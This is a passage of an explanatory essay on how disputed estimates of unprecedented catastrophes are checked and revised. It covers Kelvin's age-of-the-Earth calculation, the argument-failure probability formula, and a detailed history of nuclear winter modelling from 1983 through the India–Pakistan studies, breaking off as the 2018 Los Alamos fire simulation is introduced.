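# How disputed estimates of rare catastrophes are tested and settled, from nuclear winter to advanced AI

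## What would it mean to settle an estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened?

An estimate of a rare catastrophe is a figure for how likely a very large disaster is, or how severe it would be. An insurer can estimate the likelihood of an ordinary misfortune such as a house fire from the share of insured houses that burned last year. There are no such records for nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow if a nuclear war set cities alight, or for a particle collider destroying the Earth, because neither has ever happened. Scientists have to calculate a figure from an account of how the event would come about, and the result is called a model-based estimate.

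An insurer who misjudges how often an event happens will find out as the claims come in. A model-based estimate of an unprecedented event can't be checked against past cases in this way, so critics have to challenge its physics, inputs, arithmetic or reasoning. They have done this with estimates about nuclear winter, the collapse of tall ice cliffs in Antarctica, reactor meltdowns and colliders, and a similar argument is now under way about advanced AI. How much such criticism can settle depends on what exactly the figure estimates and which part of it is in doubt.

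### Conditional estimates, and two kinds of doubt

A conditional estimate gives what follows if a stated trigger occurs. The cooling after a given nuclear war is an example, and it carries no information about how likely the war is. An unconditional estimate covers the whole chain. Where the catastrophe can come about only through the trigger, the two are linked by a simple product, in which the vertical bar reads "given":

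P(catastrophe) = P(trigger) × P(catastrophe | trigger)

Suppose a nuclear war had a 1% chance of breaking out in a given year, and half of such wars caused a severe winter. The unconditional chance of a severe winter from nuclear war would then be 0.5% a year. Two people who agree on how likely a war is to cause a severe winter can still differ tenfold on this unconditional chance because they disagree about how likely war is.

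Doubt about the model itself comes in two forms. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values that go into a model whose form everyone accepts. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model contains the right processes in the right form. The difference matters in practice, and the best-known example where we now have the answer is the Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin's attempt to calculate the age of the Earth. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter retraced his calculation in *American Scientist* (2007).

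Kelvin treated the Earth as a rigid ball that had started out uniformly hot and had since lost heat by conduction alone. As such a ball cools, its cold outer layer thickens, and the rate at which temperature rises with depth near the surface falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the ball's age. Kelvin could therefore calculate the age from that rate. Using a rate of about 36 degrees Celsius per kilometre, a starting temperature of 3,900 degrees and laboratory figures for how fast heat spreads through rock, he estimated an age between 24 million and 400 million years. The range was wide because he was unsure of the measured quantities.

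The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. England and his co-authors put the best modern values into Kelvin's model and got 24 to 96 million years, so better parameters don't correct the estimate. Changing the model's structure helps. In 1895 John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, supposed that only a thin outer lid is solid and that the material below it churns and carries heat upward. With a lid 50 kilometres thick, the same surface measurements fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Kelvin's range fairly represented his uncertainty about the parameters but left out uncertainty about the model's structure.

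### The chance that the argument is unsound

Perry could name the process that Kelvin had left out. Usually nobody can, at the time, and a reader of a risk assessment still has to decide how far to trust it. Three philosophers took up this problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their answer starts from the observation that the report's figure is the probability of catastrophe given that its argument is sound. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, and the rules of probability then give:

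P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). It can allow for the failure of a sub-argument, for instance by giving another argument for the same point, but it cannot fully allow for the failure of its whole argument. That would take a further argument from outside the report, which might also be flawed.

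Suppose the argument looks very solid, and a reader puts the chance of a hidden flaw at one in a thousand. Suppose also that, even if the argument were flawed, the chance of the catastrophe would be only one in a thousand. The first product in the formula is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. Their sum is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A report that declares the catastrophe impossible has the same problem, because it sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the second product unchanged.

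Argument failure here means that the reasoning behind an estimate is unsound because of a wrong theory, an inadequate model or a mistaken calculation. It matters mainly for very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues point out that the same correction might barely change an estimate of 10%, raising it to 10.001%, but double an estimate of 0.001% to 0.002%.

Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate one of the two numbers that the reader has to supply, the chance of a flaw. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, and a statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received the scrutiny that the leading ones do. They treat this as a lower bound, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider dispute, adds that researchers can be expected to resist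 retracting a paper unless something compels them. Arithmetic slips are even more common. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws in roughly 11% of statistical results.

These rates show that one in a thousand is not too high a guess for P(not A), but they don't show how often a flaw hides a disaster. Most of the errors in that 11% were slips of rounding and transcription, and a safety argument with a misrounded figure is usually still right about safety. So the more minor flaws a reader counts in P(not A), the smaller P(X|not A) should be, and nobody can look up P(X|not A). If the reader in the example sets it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total drops to two in a billion, which is only double the report's figure. The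 formula proves that a very low estimate cannot be taken at face value. How far to raise the estimate depends on P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues also say is a matter of judgement.

### Theory, model and calculation

Since "the argument might be wrong" is too vague to investigate, the same paper divides an argument into three parts. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as Newtonian mechanics. The model applies the theory to the case at hand: which bodies to include when working out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, and what to neglect. The calculation gets a number out of the model. The test for theories and models is adequacy, meaning that they predict the relevant features at the precision needed, because Newton's mechanics is strictly false and perfectly good for most asteroids. With T, M and C for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation,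 the chance that all three hold is:

P(T, M, C) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The calculation is separate from the model because it can be right or wrong however good the model is. Suppose the theory has a 99.99% chance of being right, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%. The argument as a whole then has about a 1.1% chance of failing, and nearly all of that comes from the model. Confidence in well-tested physics therefore does not justify the same confidence in a particular application of it.

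The paper uses Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as its example of a failed theory, because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. England, Molnar and Richter show that this familiar explanation is mistaken. Kelvin assumed a rigid Earth, where conduction can draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so in 100 million years, about 5% of the mantle's volume, so adding radioactive heat leaves his answer almost unchanged. By the paper's own definitions, his model failed, since the theory of heat was sound but he was wrong to treat the Earth as rigid. His estimate of the Sun's age is a better example of a failed theory. He calculated that the gravitational energy released as the Sun formed could have kept it shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. Physicists did not yet know about nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun.

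The paper's example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, in which the United States exploded a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The device yielded 15 megatons. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The designers were serious people working in a hard science, and they knew the stakes were high. They understood the nuclear physics involved, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, which turned out to supply the bulk of the energy.

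NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error, not a fault in the theory of gravitation or the flight plan. Ground software recorded the push from the spacecraft's small thrusters in pound-force seconds, but the navigators' trajectory models treated the numbers as newton-seconds, so each push looked 4.45 times weaker than it was. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) gives the height reconstructed afterwards as 57 kilometres, below the 80 kilometres the craft needed to survive.

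### Objections, and the use of a second argument

An obvious complaint against the formula is that extra uncertainty cuts both ways. Perhaps the argument is flawed and the true risk is even lower than reported. Rearranging the formula shows when this can happen:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)]

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed raises the estimate whenever the catastrophe is likelier under a flawed argument than under a sound one. Ord and colleagues reply that if the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any value for the flawed case will be higher. They add that the same correction lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the probability of a disaster at 90%, but has a one in ten chance of being unsound, and the disaster has even odds in that case, the estimate falls to 86%. The correction therefore moves extreme estimates towards the middle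 and may move moderate ones in either direction, so the possibility of a flawed argument is not a general reason for alarm.

Further arguments can reduce the doubt but never remove it, since they might be flawed too. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both fail together only once in a million. With the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, the overall probability falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. The reduction is much smaller if the arguments share some data or an assumption. If the second argument fails one time in ten when the first does, both fail once in ten thousand, and the overall probability is about one in ten million, some fifty times higher than with full independence.

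Independent methods are less likely to fail together, but they still can. Kelvin estimated the ages of the Earth and the Sun by separate lines of reasoning, and the results agreed. According to American Scientist, this undoubtedly strengthened his confidence, but both estimates were wrong, for different reasons. The agreement was also a weak test, because a range as wide as 24 to 400 million years easily overlaps with an upper limit of 100 million. Disagreement between two methods is often more useful, if somebody acts on it. The navigators of the Mars orbiter computed its path in three ways, and the one that used only the shift in radio frequency consistently put the spacecraft closer to the planet than the other two did. According to NASA, nobody resolved the discrepancy.

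*Probing the Improbable* also proposes replication by other people and a "red team" of devil's advocates who try to demonstrate a risk while a "blue team" assesses it. Another remedy is to check the model against smaller disasters. If it also yields a rate for milder, more common accidents, analysts can compare that rate with experience. Ord and colleagues think such methods could in many cases cut the probability of error by several orders of magnitude, though this is not a measured result.

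Some readers worried that the argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. The reply is that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel. This reply works for pencils, but it also shows that the size of P(X|not A) depends on a mechanism that people have some reason to take seriously, and critics and defenders of a risky project may well disagree about whether there is one.

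The last objection is that the philosophers' own argument might be mistaken. They accept this and calculate its effect. If there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the probability in the example becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. Even a reader who thinks the philosophers are probably wrong should therefore raise the reported figure a hundredfold. This calculation has the same weakness as the example, because the one in a million rests on the same guess about P(X|not A).

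### Four things that can be settled separately

Scientists may mean any of four things when they call a question like this settled, and an estimate can be settled in one of these senses but not in the other three.

People who call such an estimate settled may mean that the mechanism exists, for example that smoke from burning cities can rise high enough to stay aloft, or that a tall enough ice cliff collapses under its own weight. Evidence for this can come from an analogue, a real event that shares part of the mechanism, or from a precursor, a real event in which some but not all of the steps towards an accident occurred. A single good case can be enough to establish that a process is real, but it is weak evidence of how often or on what scale the process will operate.

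A separate question is how large the effect would be if the trigger occurred. The answer is a conditional estimate with a range. Researchers narrow the range by measuring the inputs better and by model intercomparison, in which several groups run their models on the same inputs to trace why their results differ. The range can still narrow around the wrong value, as it did in Kelvin's case.

The probability of the whole event is usually the hardest to estimate, because it depends on the likelihood of the trigger as well as everything that follows. When the estimate is very small, the chance that the argument behind it is flawed can be much larger than the estimate itself. Researchers in these disputes repeatedly use two methods to address the lack of cases. In a bounding argument, they try to show that a risk cannot exceed some level because the same process has already occurred many times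 in nature without causing a catastrophe. In structured expert judgement, they follow a formal procedure to collect and combine experts' probabilities, sometimes giving more weight to experts who did better on questions with known answers.

An estimate may also be good enough to support one decision and useless for another. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire is not worth attention, but the same chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that a very low estimated probability of disaster is not robust when the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. A court ruling on a dangerous experiment therefore has more to examine than the number.

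The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows that an estimate can fail as a prediction and still work as a safety limit, in this case for aircrews. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, dispute the test's reputation as a complete surprise. Eleven days before the shot, the device's designers at the Los Alamos laboratory sent the test's scientific leaders both a most probable yield and a maximum possible one. The actual yield, 15 megatons, was above the most probable figure but within what the designers thought possible. The rule was to protect people according to the maximum and equipment according to the most probable figure. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, set the distances for aircraft using an even higher limit of his own, which Kunkle and Ristvet think may have saved lives. These limits did nothing for the islanders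 downwind, about 665 of whom received excessive doses of radiation. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, a correct yield figure would not have spared them either, because a blast of the expected size would still have sent up a cloud large enough to drop fallout on their atolls. One of the two historians worked at Los Alamos, which had a reputation to defend, but their evidence for the maximum yield estimate is a radiotelegram of 18 February 1954.

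The disputes over nuclear winter, ice cliffs, reactors, colliders and, more recently, AI can each be judged on these four counts: the mechanism, the size of the effect if the trigger occurs, the overall probability, and the estimate's use in decisions. Few of these disputes end with the first estimate fully accepted or rejected. More often, reviewers accept part of a study, such as its mechanism or method, but reject its numbers or widen their range.

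By the end of the nineteenth century, geologists had accepted Kelvin's argument that the Earth's age was limited and had to be estimated by quantitative reasoning, though his own estimate was losing support. His cooling calculation is still used to study the ocean floor, where it accounts well for how the sea deepens away from the volcanic ridges. Radiometric dating settled the Earth's age in the mid-twentieth century. The reason for Kelvin's error took longer to settle, and in 2007, England, Molnar and Richter wrote that most geologists still blamed radioactivity.

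## How was the first nuclear winter estimate revised in the 1980s?

The five scientists who first calculated the cooling from a nuclear war, in 1983, knew that their model lacked oceans, winds and seasons, whereas Kelvin's estimate failed because he left out a process that he didn't know mattered. Over the next seven years, the five and other groups added the missing features. How closely the later results matched the first estimate depends partly on which of the 1983 temperatures they are compared with.

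### From burning cities to a cold surface

A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires across hundreds of square kilometres. As wood, oil, plastics and asphalt burn, a few per cent of their mass becomes smoke. Part of the smoke is soot, the black carbon that absorbs light most strongly. The heat of the fire typically lifts the smoke to between 1 and 7 kilometres, though the plume over Hamburg in the Second World War may have reached 13.

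Levi and Rothman's *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review for *Physics Today*, explains that soot causes the reverse of a greenhouse effect. Soot absorbs incoming sunlight but lets most of the ground's infrared heat escape to space, so the ground cools while the smoky layer warms. Cold air under warm air tends to stay where it is, so less rain falls to wash the smoke out. The warmed smoke also rises, a process known as lofting, and can stay above the rain clouds for a year or more.

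The height of the soot greatly affects how much the surface cools. Levi and Rothman show this with a deliberately crude calculation in which the surface starts at 30°C and a layer of soot absorbs all the sunlight. The surface falls to −39°C if the soot is above the air's greenhouse gases, but only to 9°C if it is below them, because the gases then trap the heat that the soot gives off.

The amount of soot enters through a number called the absorption optical depth, written τ. Turco, Toon and colleagues, in *Climate and Smoke*, their 1990 reassessment of the theory, take each gram of soot to absorb the light falling on about 7 square metres, which gives:

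τ = 7 × (soot in grams) / (area in square metres)

share of sunlight reaching the ground ≈ e^(−1.73τ)

The factor 1.73 accounts for the average slant of the Sun's rays. About 36 million tonnes of soot, spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, make τ equal to 1 and block about 82% of the sunlight. Doubling the soot raises that to 97%. The second 36 million tonnes block much less light than the first, so a large error in the amount of soot can produce a smaller error in the cooling.

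### The 1983 estimate

Earlier worries about nuclear war and climate focused on dust. The 1815 eruption of Tambora threw up roughly as much fine material as a large war might, and the average temperature of the Northern Hemisphere may have dropped by less than one degree the following year. A few studies in the 1960s mentioned smoke in passing. In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks quantified its effect by estimating how much sunlight would be lost if a war burned a million square kilometres of forest. They added that burning cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke.

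Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan used this idea to estimate temperatures in *Nuclear winter*, which *Science* published in December 1983. They ran about 50 cases. The baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons, with 1,000 falling on urban and industrial targets and the rest on military ones. They calculated the source term, the smoke released at the start, by multiplying four quantities: the area burned, the fuel burned per unit of area, the fraction of fuel that becomes smoke, and the fraction of smoke that survives the first "black rain". For the outer parts of cities, these were 228,000 square kilometres, 15 kilograms per square metre, 4.5% and 75%, giving 115 million tonnes of smoke. City centres, forests and smouldering fires brought the total to about 225 million tonnes.

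Their one-dimensional climate model represented the whole globe as a single column of air, in which heat moved up and down by radiation and convection. It had no sideways wind, and smoke covered the hemisphere evenly from the start. The model used annual average sunlight, so it had no seasons. Its surface was either all land or all ocean.

In the baseline case, the all-land planet cooled by about 30°C within 20 days and was still below normal after a year. In many of the cases, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C, which is 28 to 38 degrees below the normal annual land average of about 13°C. From runs with an all-ocean surface, the group judged that real oceans would make the drop about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts. For the baseline, that means a drop of roughly 21 degrees inland and 9 on the coast.

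The group had adapted its method from work on volcanoes. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, wrote that the method's results for past eruptions agreed well with measurements. This was a real check, but those eruptions had usually caused cooling of a fraction of a degree, and the check tested how the method treated volcanic dust, which scatters much more light than it absorbs.

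### Checking the smoke

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, assigned the first full review to a committee of 18 scientists under George Carrier of Harvard. The committee reported in December 1984, in a volume dated 1985. It assumed a war and an area of burning city similar to those in the first estimate, but halved the area of burning forest to 250,000 square kilometres. According to Levi and Rothman, its central estimate was 180 million tonnes of smoke, with a range of 20 to 650 million.

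The central case still had an optical depth of about 1.4, close to the 1983 value and enough to block nine-tenths of the sunlight, but the range spanned a factor of more than thirty. Levi and Rothman treated every value within each input's range as equally likely and got an estimate of 4 to 318 million tonnes. The low end of their range might cause hardly any cooling. They considered the 1983 figure for burning city area possible but very improbable, because it would include nearly every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed countries.

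All of this was uncertainty about parameters. The committee accepted the mechanism and called nuclear winter a clear possibility, but it also made plain how little anyone knew about the smoke. Adding oceans, winds and seasons was a structural change that required a different kind of model.

### From one dimension to three

A three-dimensional climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes by latitude, longitude and height, and calculates how air and heat move between them. The first studies of nuclear war to use such models appeared at about the same time as the 1983 paper, but each included only part of the interaction between smoke and wind. In some, the smoke stayed in place while the model calculated how the winds would respond. In another, ordinary winds carried the smoke, but the smoke did not affect the winds.

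In 1984, Michael MacCracken and a colleague at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated the release of 150 million tonnes of smoke at five points in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union and let it drift. In the simulated July, the land beneath the smoke cooled by 30 to 35 degrees, but large parts of the globe hardly changed. With a tenth of the smoke, only a few spots cooled, and only by a few degrees.

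Patchy smoke blocks less sunlight than the same amount of smoke spread evenly, because light fades exponentially as it passes through smoke. At an optical depth of 2, an even layer lets through about 14% of the light from an overhead Sun. If the same soot covers only half the area and the other half is clear, about 51% gets through on average. In the Livermore model this effect was short-lived, because after a month the smoke was about as evenly spread as the 1983 group had assumed.

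Lofting, in which smoke absorbs sunlight and rises, changed the estimate in the other direction. Robert Malone's group at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, simulated it using a model with 20 vertical levels. They put 170 million tonnes of smoke between 2 and 5 kilometres up, and part of it climbed to between 15 and 25 kilometres. After three weeks, a July simulation had ten times as much smoke left as one in which the smoke could not heat the air. In January, it had three times as much.

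Starley Thompson, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, ran similar simulations. Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, cites Thompson's work and two other modelling studies for cooling of up to 35 degrees within a week in the summer half of the year. That was the most extreme local cooling, and the averages were much lower. Thompson and his colleague Stephen Schneider returned to the question in June 1986 in *Nuclear winter reappraised*. They assumed that the smoke was mixed evenly with the air up to 7 kilometres, which put half of it below 2.8 kilometres. This was the lowest of the main smoke profiles then in use. According to the 1990 reassessment, 25 to 40% of smoke released this way would escape being rained out, compared with up to 60% for a higher release. Much of the remaining disagreement was therefore about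 how high the fires would send the smoke.

The US Air Force had its own scientists follow the research. In *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*, Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988) concluded that later studies predicted less surface cooling than earlier ones for the same amount of soot.

### The international study and the authors' own reassessment

The international Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) published its assessment in January 1986. Its *Executive Summary* describes a war of about 6,000 megatons that leaves 50 to 150 million tonnes of smoke in the air after the first rain, about 30 million of it black carbon. From spring to early autumn, land under dense smoke could cool by 20 to 40 degrees within days, and average summer temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes could fall to those of autumn or early winter for weeks.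 After a winter war, conditions in many areas might be no worse than a severe winter there. The one-dimensional model could not have shown this seasonal difference because it used year-round average sunlight.

SCOPE accepted that smoke from the fires would block sunlight, and it expected several degrees of cooling to last for months or years. Its review was only partly independent of the earlier research, because Turco, Ackerman and Crutzen had worked on that research and were among the six scientists who wrote SCOPE's volume on physical effects.

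In January 1990 the original five scientists published their reassessment in *Science*. They reported that after a war in July, land between 30°N and 70°N would cool by an average of about 5 degrees with little smoke (τ = 0.3), 13 degrees with a moderate amount (τ = 1) and 22 degrees with a large amount (τ = 3). For the most likely amounts of soot, they gave an overall range of 10 to 20 degrees of cooling, with local drops of up to 35 degrees and summer frost in some regions.

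They also listed the errors in their 1983 estimates. Their figure for the amount of fuel had been two to three times too high, their figure for the soot from each tonne of fuel about five times too low, and their figure for the soot removed by rain about two times too high. Their figure for how strongly the soot absorbed light had been roughly right. The errors largely offset one another, although the optical depth in the new central case was 2.3, well above the old 1.4.

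The table sets the 1983 baseline beside three of the later estimates.

| Estimate | War | Smoke | Season | Typical cooling over land | Largest cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nuclear winter*, 1983 | 5,000 megatons | About 225 million tonnes, 10–20% of it soot | Annual average | About 30°C on an all-land planet | 30–35°C |
| Livermore model, 1984 | City fires of the 1983 baseline | 150 million tonnes | July | Little change over large areas | 30–35°C under smoke |
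| SCOPE, 1986 | About 6,000 megatons | 50–150 million tonnes, including about 30 million of black carbon | Spring to early autumn | Summer falls to autumn or early-winter levels | 20–40°C under dense smoke |
| Turco and colleagues, 1990 | Full-scale exchange | About 105 million tonnes of soot, a fifth of it soon rained out | July | 10–20°C | Up to 35°C |

The last figure in the smoke column can't be compared directly with the first three, because it counts only soot and they count all smoke. Counted as soot, the 1983 baseline is between 23 and 45 million tonnes. The estimated soot had therefore at least doubled by 1990, but the estimated cooling had not grown, because the climate was now thought to be less sensitive.

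Turco and colleagues present this stability as a sign of a maturing science, saying that no change to the predicted effects had exceeded a factor of two. This is weaker support than it sounds, because errors that cancel for one war may not cancel for another, and the estimates now depended more on which fuels burned. In the 1990 figures, oil, plastics and asphalt make up less than a fifth of the burned fuel but produce about three-fifths of the soot, so a war that spared the refineries could have quite different effects.

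### The critics and the replies

Some critics disputed the estimate's inputs, and part of their criticism was accepted. In 1985 Richard Small and Brian Bush calculated that explosions over rural targets would burn only a tenth to a hundredth of the fuel others had assumed. SCOPE's scientists questioned some of their assumptions and raised the figure about tenfold. In 1990 the original authors nonetheless adopted the low estimate. Burning vegetation, including the forest fires with which Crutzen and Birks had begun, then supplied less than half a million of their 105 million tonnes of soot.

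Joyce Penner and her colleagues argued that rain, or dust drawn into the fires, might remove much more of the soot. Turco's group replied that her simulations treated soot particles as round and water-attracting, although laboratory tests showed that fresh soot takes up water poorly. With the measured values, they expected about 10% of the soot to be removed in one of her simulations. In most of the Air Force group's five simulations of a city fire, less than 5% was removed. Both sides relied on small fires and calculations because nobody had measured the smoke from a burning modern city.

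Edward Teller, the nuclear physicist at Livermore, raised a broader objection. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), he argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know whether the climate would cool, though he did not directly deny that it might. He also called Sagan a "propagandizer". Turco and colleagues partly conceded the point about uncertainty in 1990, when they wrote that no reliable method existed for calculating the overall uncertainty. But this kind of uncertainty does not favour a mild outcome over a severe one, and a 1983 study from Teller's own laboratory, described by Portside (2024), had found severe cooling of up to 30 degrees over continental land.

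Other critics attacked how Sagan and his colleagues had presented the work. Russell Seitz, a physicist who had opposed the theory since the 1980s, collected several of these complaints in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity", and George Rathjens of MIT called it the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Seitz objected especially to Sagan's talk of human extinction, and he compared later results with the −25°C estimated in 1983.

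Much of the dispute over whether the predicted cooling had shrunk comes from comparing later results with different versions of the 1983 estimate. The 1983 figure of −25°C was for a planet without oceans. The cooling of 10 to 20 degrees in the 1990 paper is about half of what that figure implied, and Browne (1990) reported in the *New York Times* that the scientists had lowered their estimate. But in the 1990 paper, Turco and colleagues gave their 1983 result as an average land cooling of 10 to 25 degrees, and they halved the all-land cooling to allow for oceans when they plotted one-dimensional results beside newer ones. By that comparison, little had changed. Theirs is the fairer test of the physics, since they had discussed the effect of oceans from the start, but Seitz's comparison better reflects what the public had heard, because the abstract of the 1983 paper gave the subfreezing temperatures.

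The critics' strongest argument was about policy. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) called for cutting arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size, so that no war could set off the catastrophe. People who thought the threshold was very low often cited one of the 50 cases, in which an attack on cities with only 100 megatons cooled the land as sharply as the baseline. Levi and Rothman found that the group had changed several inputs for this case, which together raised the smoke nearly tenfold. The bombs would also have to fall only on the built-up centres of about 1,000 cities, with a combined population of more than 500 million. The case therefore did not show that any small nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter.

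### What was settled by 1990

The mechanism was widely accepted. Three large assessments, by the National Research Council, the Royal Society of Canada and SCOPE, had all found nuclear winter a clear possibility, and even Teller did not dispute the basic physics in his objection. The evidence for lofting, in which sunlight heats smoke and makes it rise, came mainly from simulations, with some support from dust storms on Mars, where dust rises in the same way.

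The models had come to give similar results for a given amount of smoke, but the amount of smoke a given war would produce was still uncertain. After allowing for the models' different smoke assumptions, Turco and colleagues found that the predicted falls in land temperature differed by less than 50%. In their 1990 table, however, the optical depth of the smoke ranges from 0.24, which would block a third of the sunlight, to 10.4, which would block practically all of it. Better climate models could not narrow that range because it came from the fires.

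All these estimates were conditional on a war, so none gave the overall probability of a nuclear winter. SCOPE's later scenarios did not assign probabilities to their different amounts of smoke, and Turco and colleagues accepted that uncertainty about how a war would unfold could never be fully resolved.

The estimate supported a general warning that countries far from the fighting could suffer badly, but Sagan could not use it to work out a safe size for an arsenal, as he had wanted to. The Air Force had asked Muench's group for more quantitative estimates of how the smoke would affect its operations, but the group found the uncertainties about fuel and soot too large and settled for continuing to review the research.

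## Why do nuclear winter models still disagree?

Research since 2007 has also centred on how much smoke a war would produce, which was still uncertain in 1990. Two groups have studied the same hypothetical war between India and Pakistan using the same climate model. One predicts a nuclear winter and the other does not, because they start the model with different amounts of soot at different heights.

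### A small war and 5 million tonnes of soot

In 2007 Brian Toon and Richard Turco, two of the five scientists behind the 1983 estimate, joined Alan Robock of Rutgers University and others to study what a much smaller war would do. In their scenario, India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's largest cities. Together the bombs have less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals, according to a paper by Robock's group, *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*.

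Toon's group estimated the smoke in a companion paper. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020), a retired atmospheric scientist's comparison of the rival studies, describes their method. They assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. They had little data on how much flammable material South Asian cities contain, so they estimated it from population density and figures for developed countries, which they halved. After subtracting 20% for soot lost in early rain, they estimated 1 to 5 million tonnes. Most of the later argument concerns the 5 million tonne figure.

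Five million tonnes of soot is about a twentieth of the amount in the 1990 central case for a full-scale war. If it spread evenly around the globe, it would block about 11% of sunlight according to the formula Turco and colleagues used in 1990, and half as much soot would block about 6%. An error in the amount of soot therefore causes a nearly proportional error in the estimated loss of sunlight for a small war, but not for a full-scale one.

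How long the soot stays up depends on how high sunlight lofts it. Over India the stratosphere, the calm layer above the weather, begins at 16 to 19 kilometres. A city fire would usually leave its smoke a few kilometres below that, and sunlight would have to lift it the rest of the way. Robock's group found that the smoke would climb far into the stratosphere, where little removes it. Simulations in the 1980s covered only 20 to 40 days and extended to a height of 20 to 32 kilometres, so they could not have tracked the smoke that high.

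Michael MacCracken, who led the 1984 Livermore simulations, publicly reviewed the climate paper and called its scenario "really far-fetched". He thought it was a worst case because it assumed that all the bombs hit the largest cities at nearly the same time, almost all the fuel burns in the intense phase of the fire, each tonne of fuel yields a lot of soot, rain removes little of it, and all the smoke reaches the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. He also doubted the fuel figures, because most buildings in the regions most likely to be attacked are not made of wood.

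In *Reply to comments on “Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts”*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) answered that their fuel loads and soot yields were those used in the 1980s, including by researchers whom the US Department of Defense had supported. They accepted that they had put all the smoke in the upper troposphere, that its real distribution with height was not well known, and that surveying cities for fuel would be useful. They said they could not judge how likely a regional nuclear war was and were calculating only its consequences.

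Michael Mills and colleagues repeated the scenario in 2014 with a model that included atmospheric chemistry, the deep ocean and sea ice. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, they calculated that the soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. According to Hess, they found that average surface temperatures would be the coldest in 1,000 years and growing seasons would be up to 40 days shorter. The soot would also heat the stratosphere, speeding up the reactions that destroy ozone, and ozone over populated areas would fall by 20 to 50%. UCAR's *WACCM Model Simulates Global Environmental Effects of a Regional Nuclear War* puts the resulting increase in damaging summer ultraviolet light at mid-latitudes at 30 to 80%.

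*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulates the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot, an amount originally estimated for an attack on cities with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each. In the simulation, average global temperatures fell by more than 8 degrees, and much of the Northern Hemisphere was below freezing in summer. An older, coarser model gave similar results in 2007. In the newer model, soot particles stick together and grow, so they fall sooner, but the cooling was no weaker. This is not surprising, because with so much soot, what remains still blocks most of the light. A shorter soot lifetime would matter more with 5 million tonnes, and Mills's group had kept their particles at a fixed size.

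None of these studies simulated the fires. Each started with the soot already high in the air.

### The Los Alamos fire

Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory tried to calculate that missing stage. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they simulated the fireball, the fire and the rising smoke from one of the 15-kiloton bombs, then put the soot from 100 such fires into a climate model.

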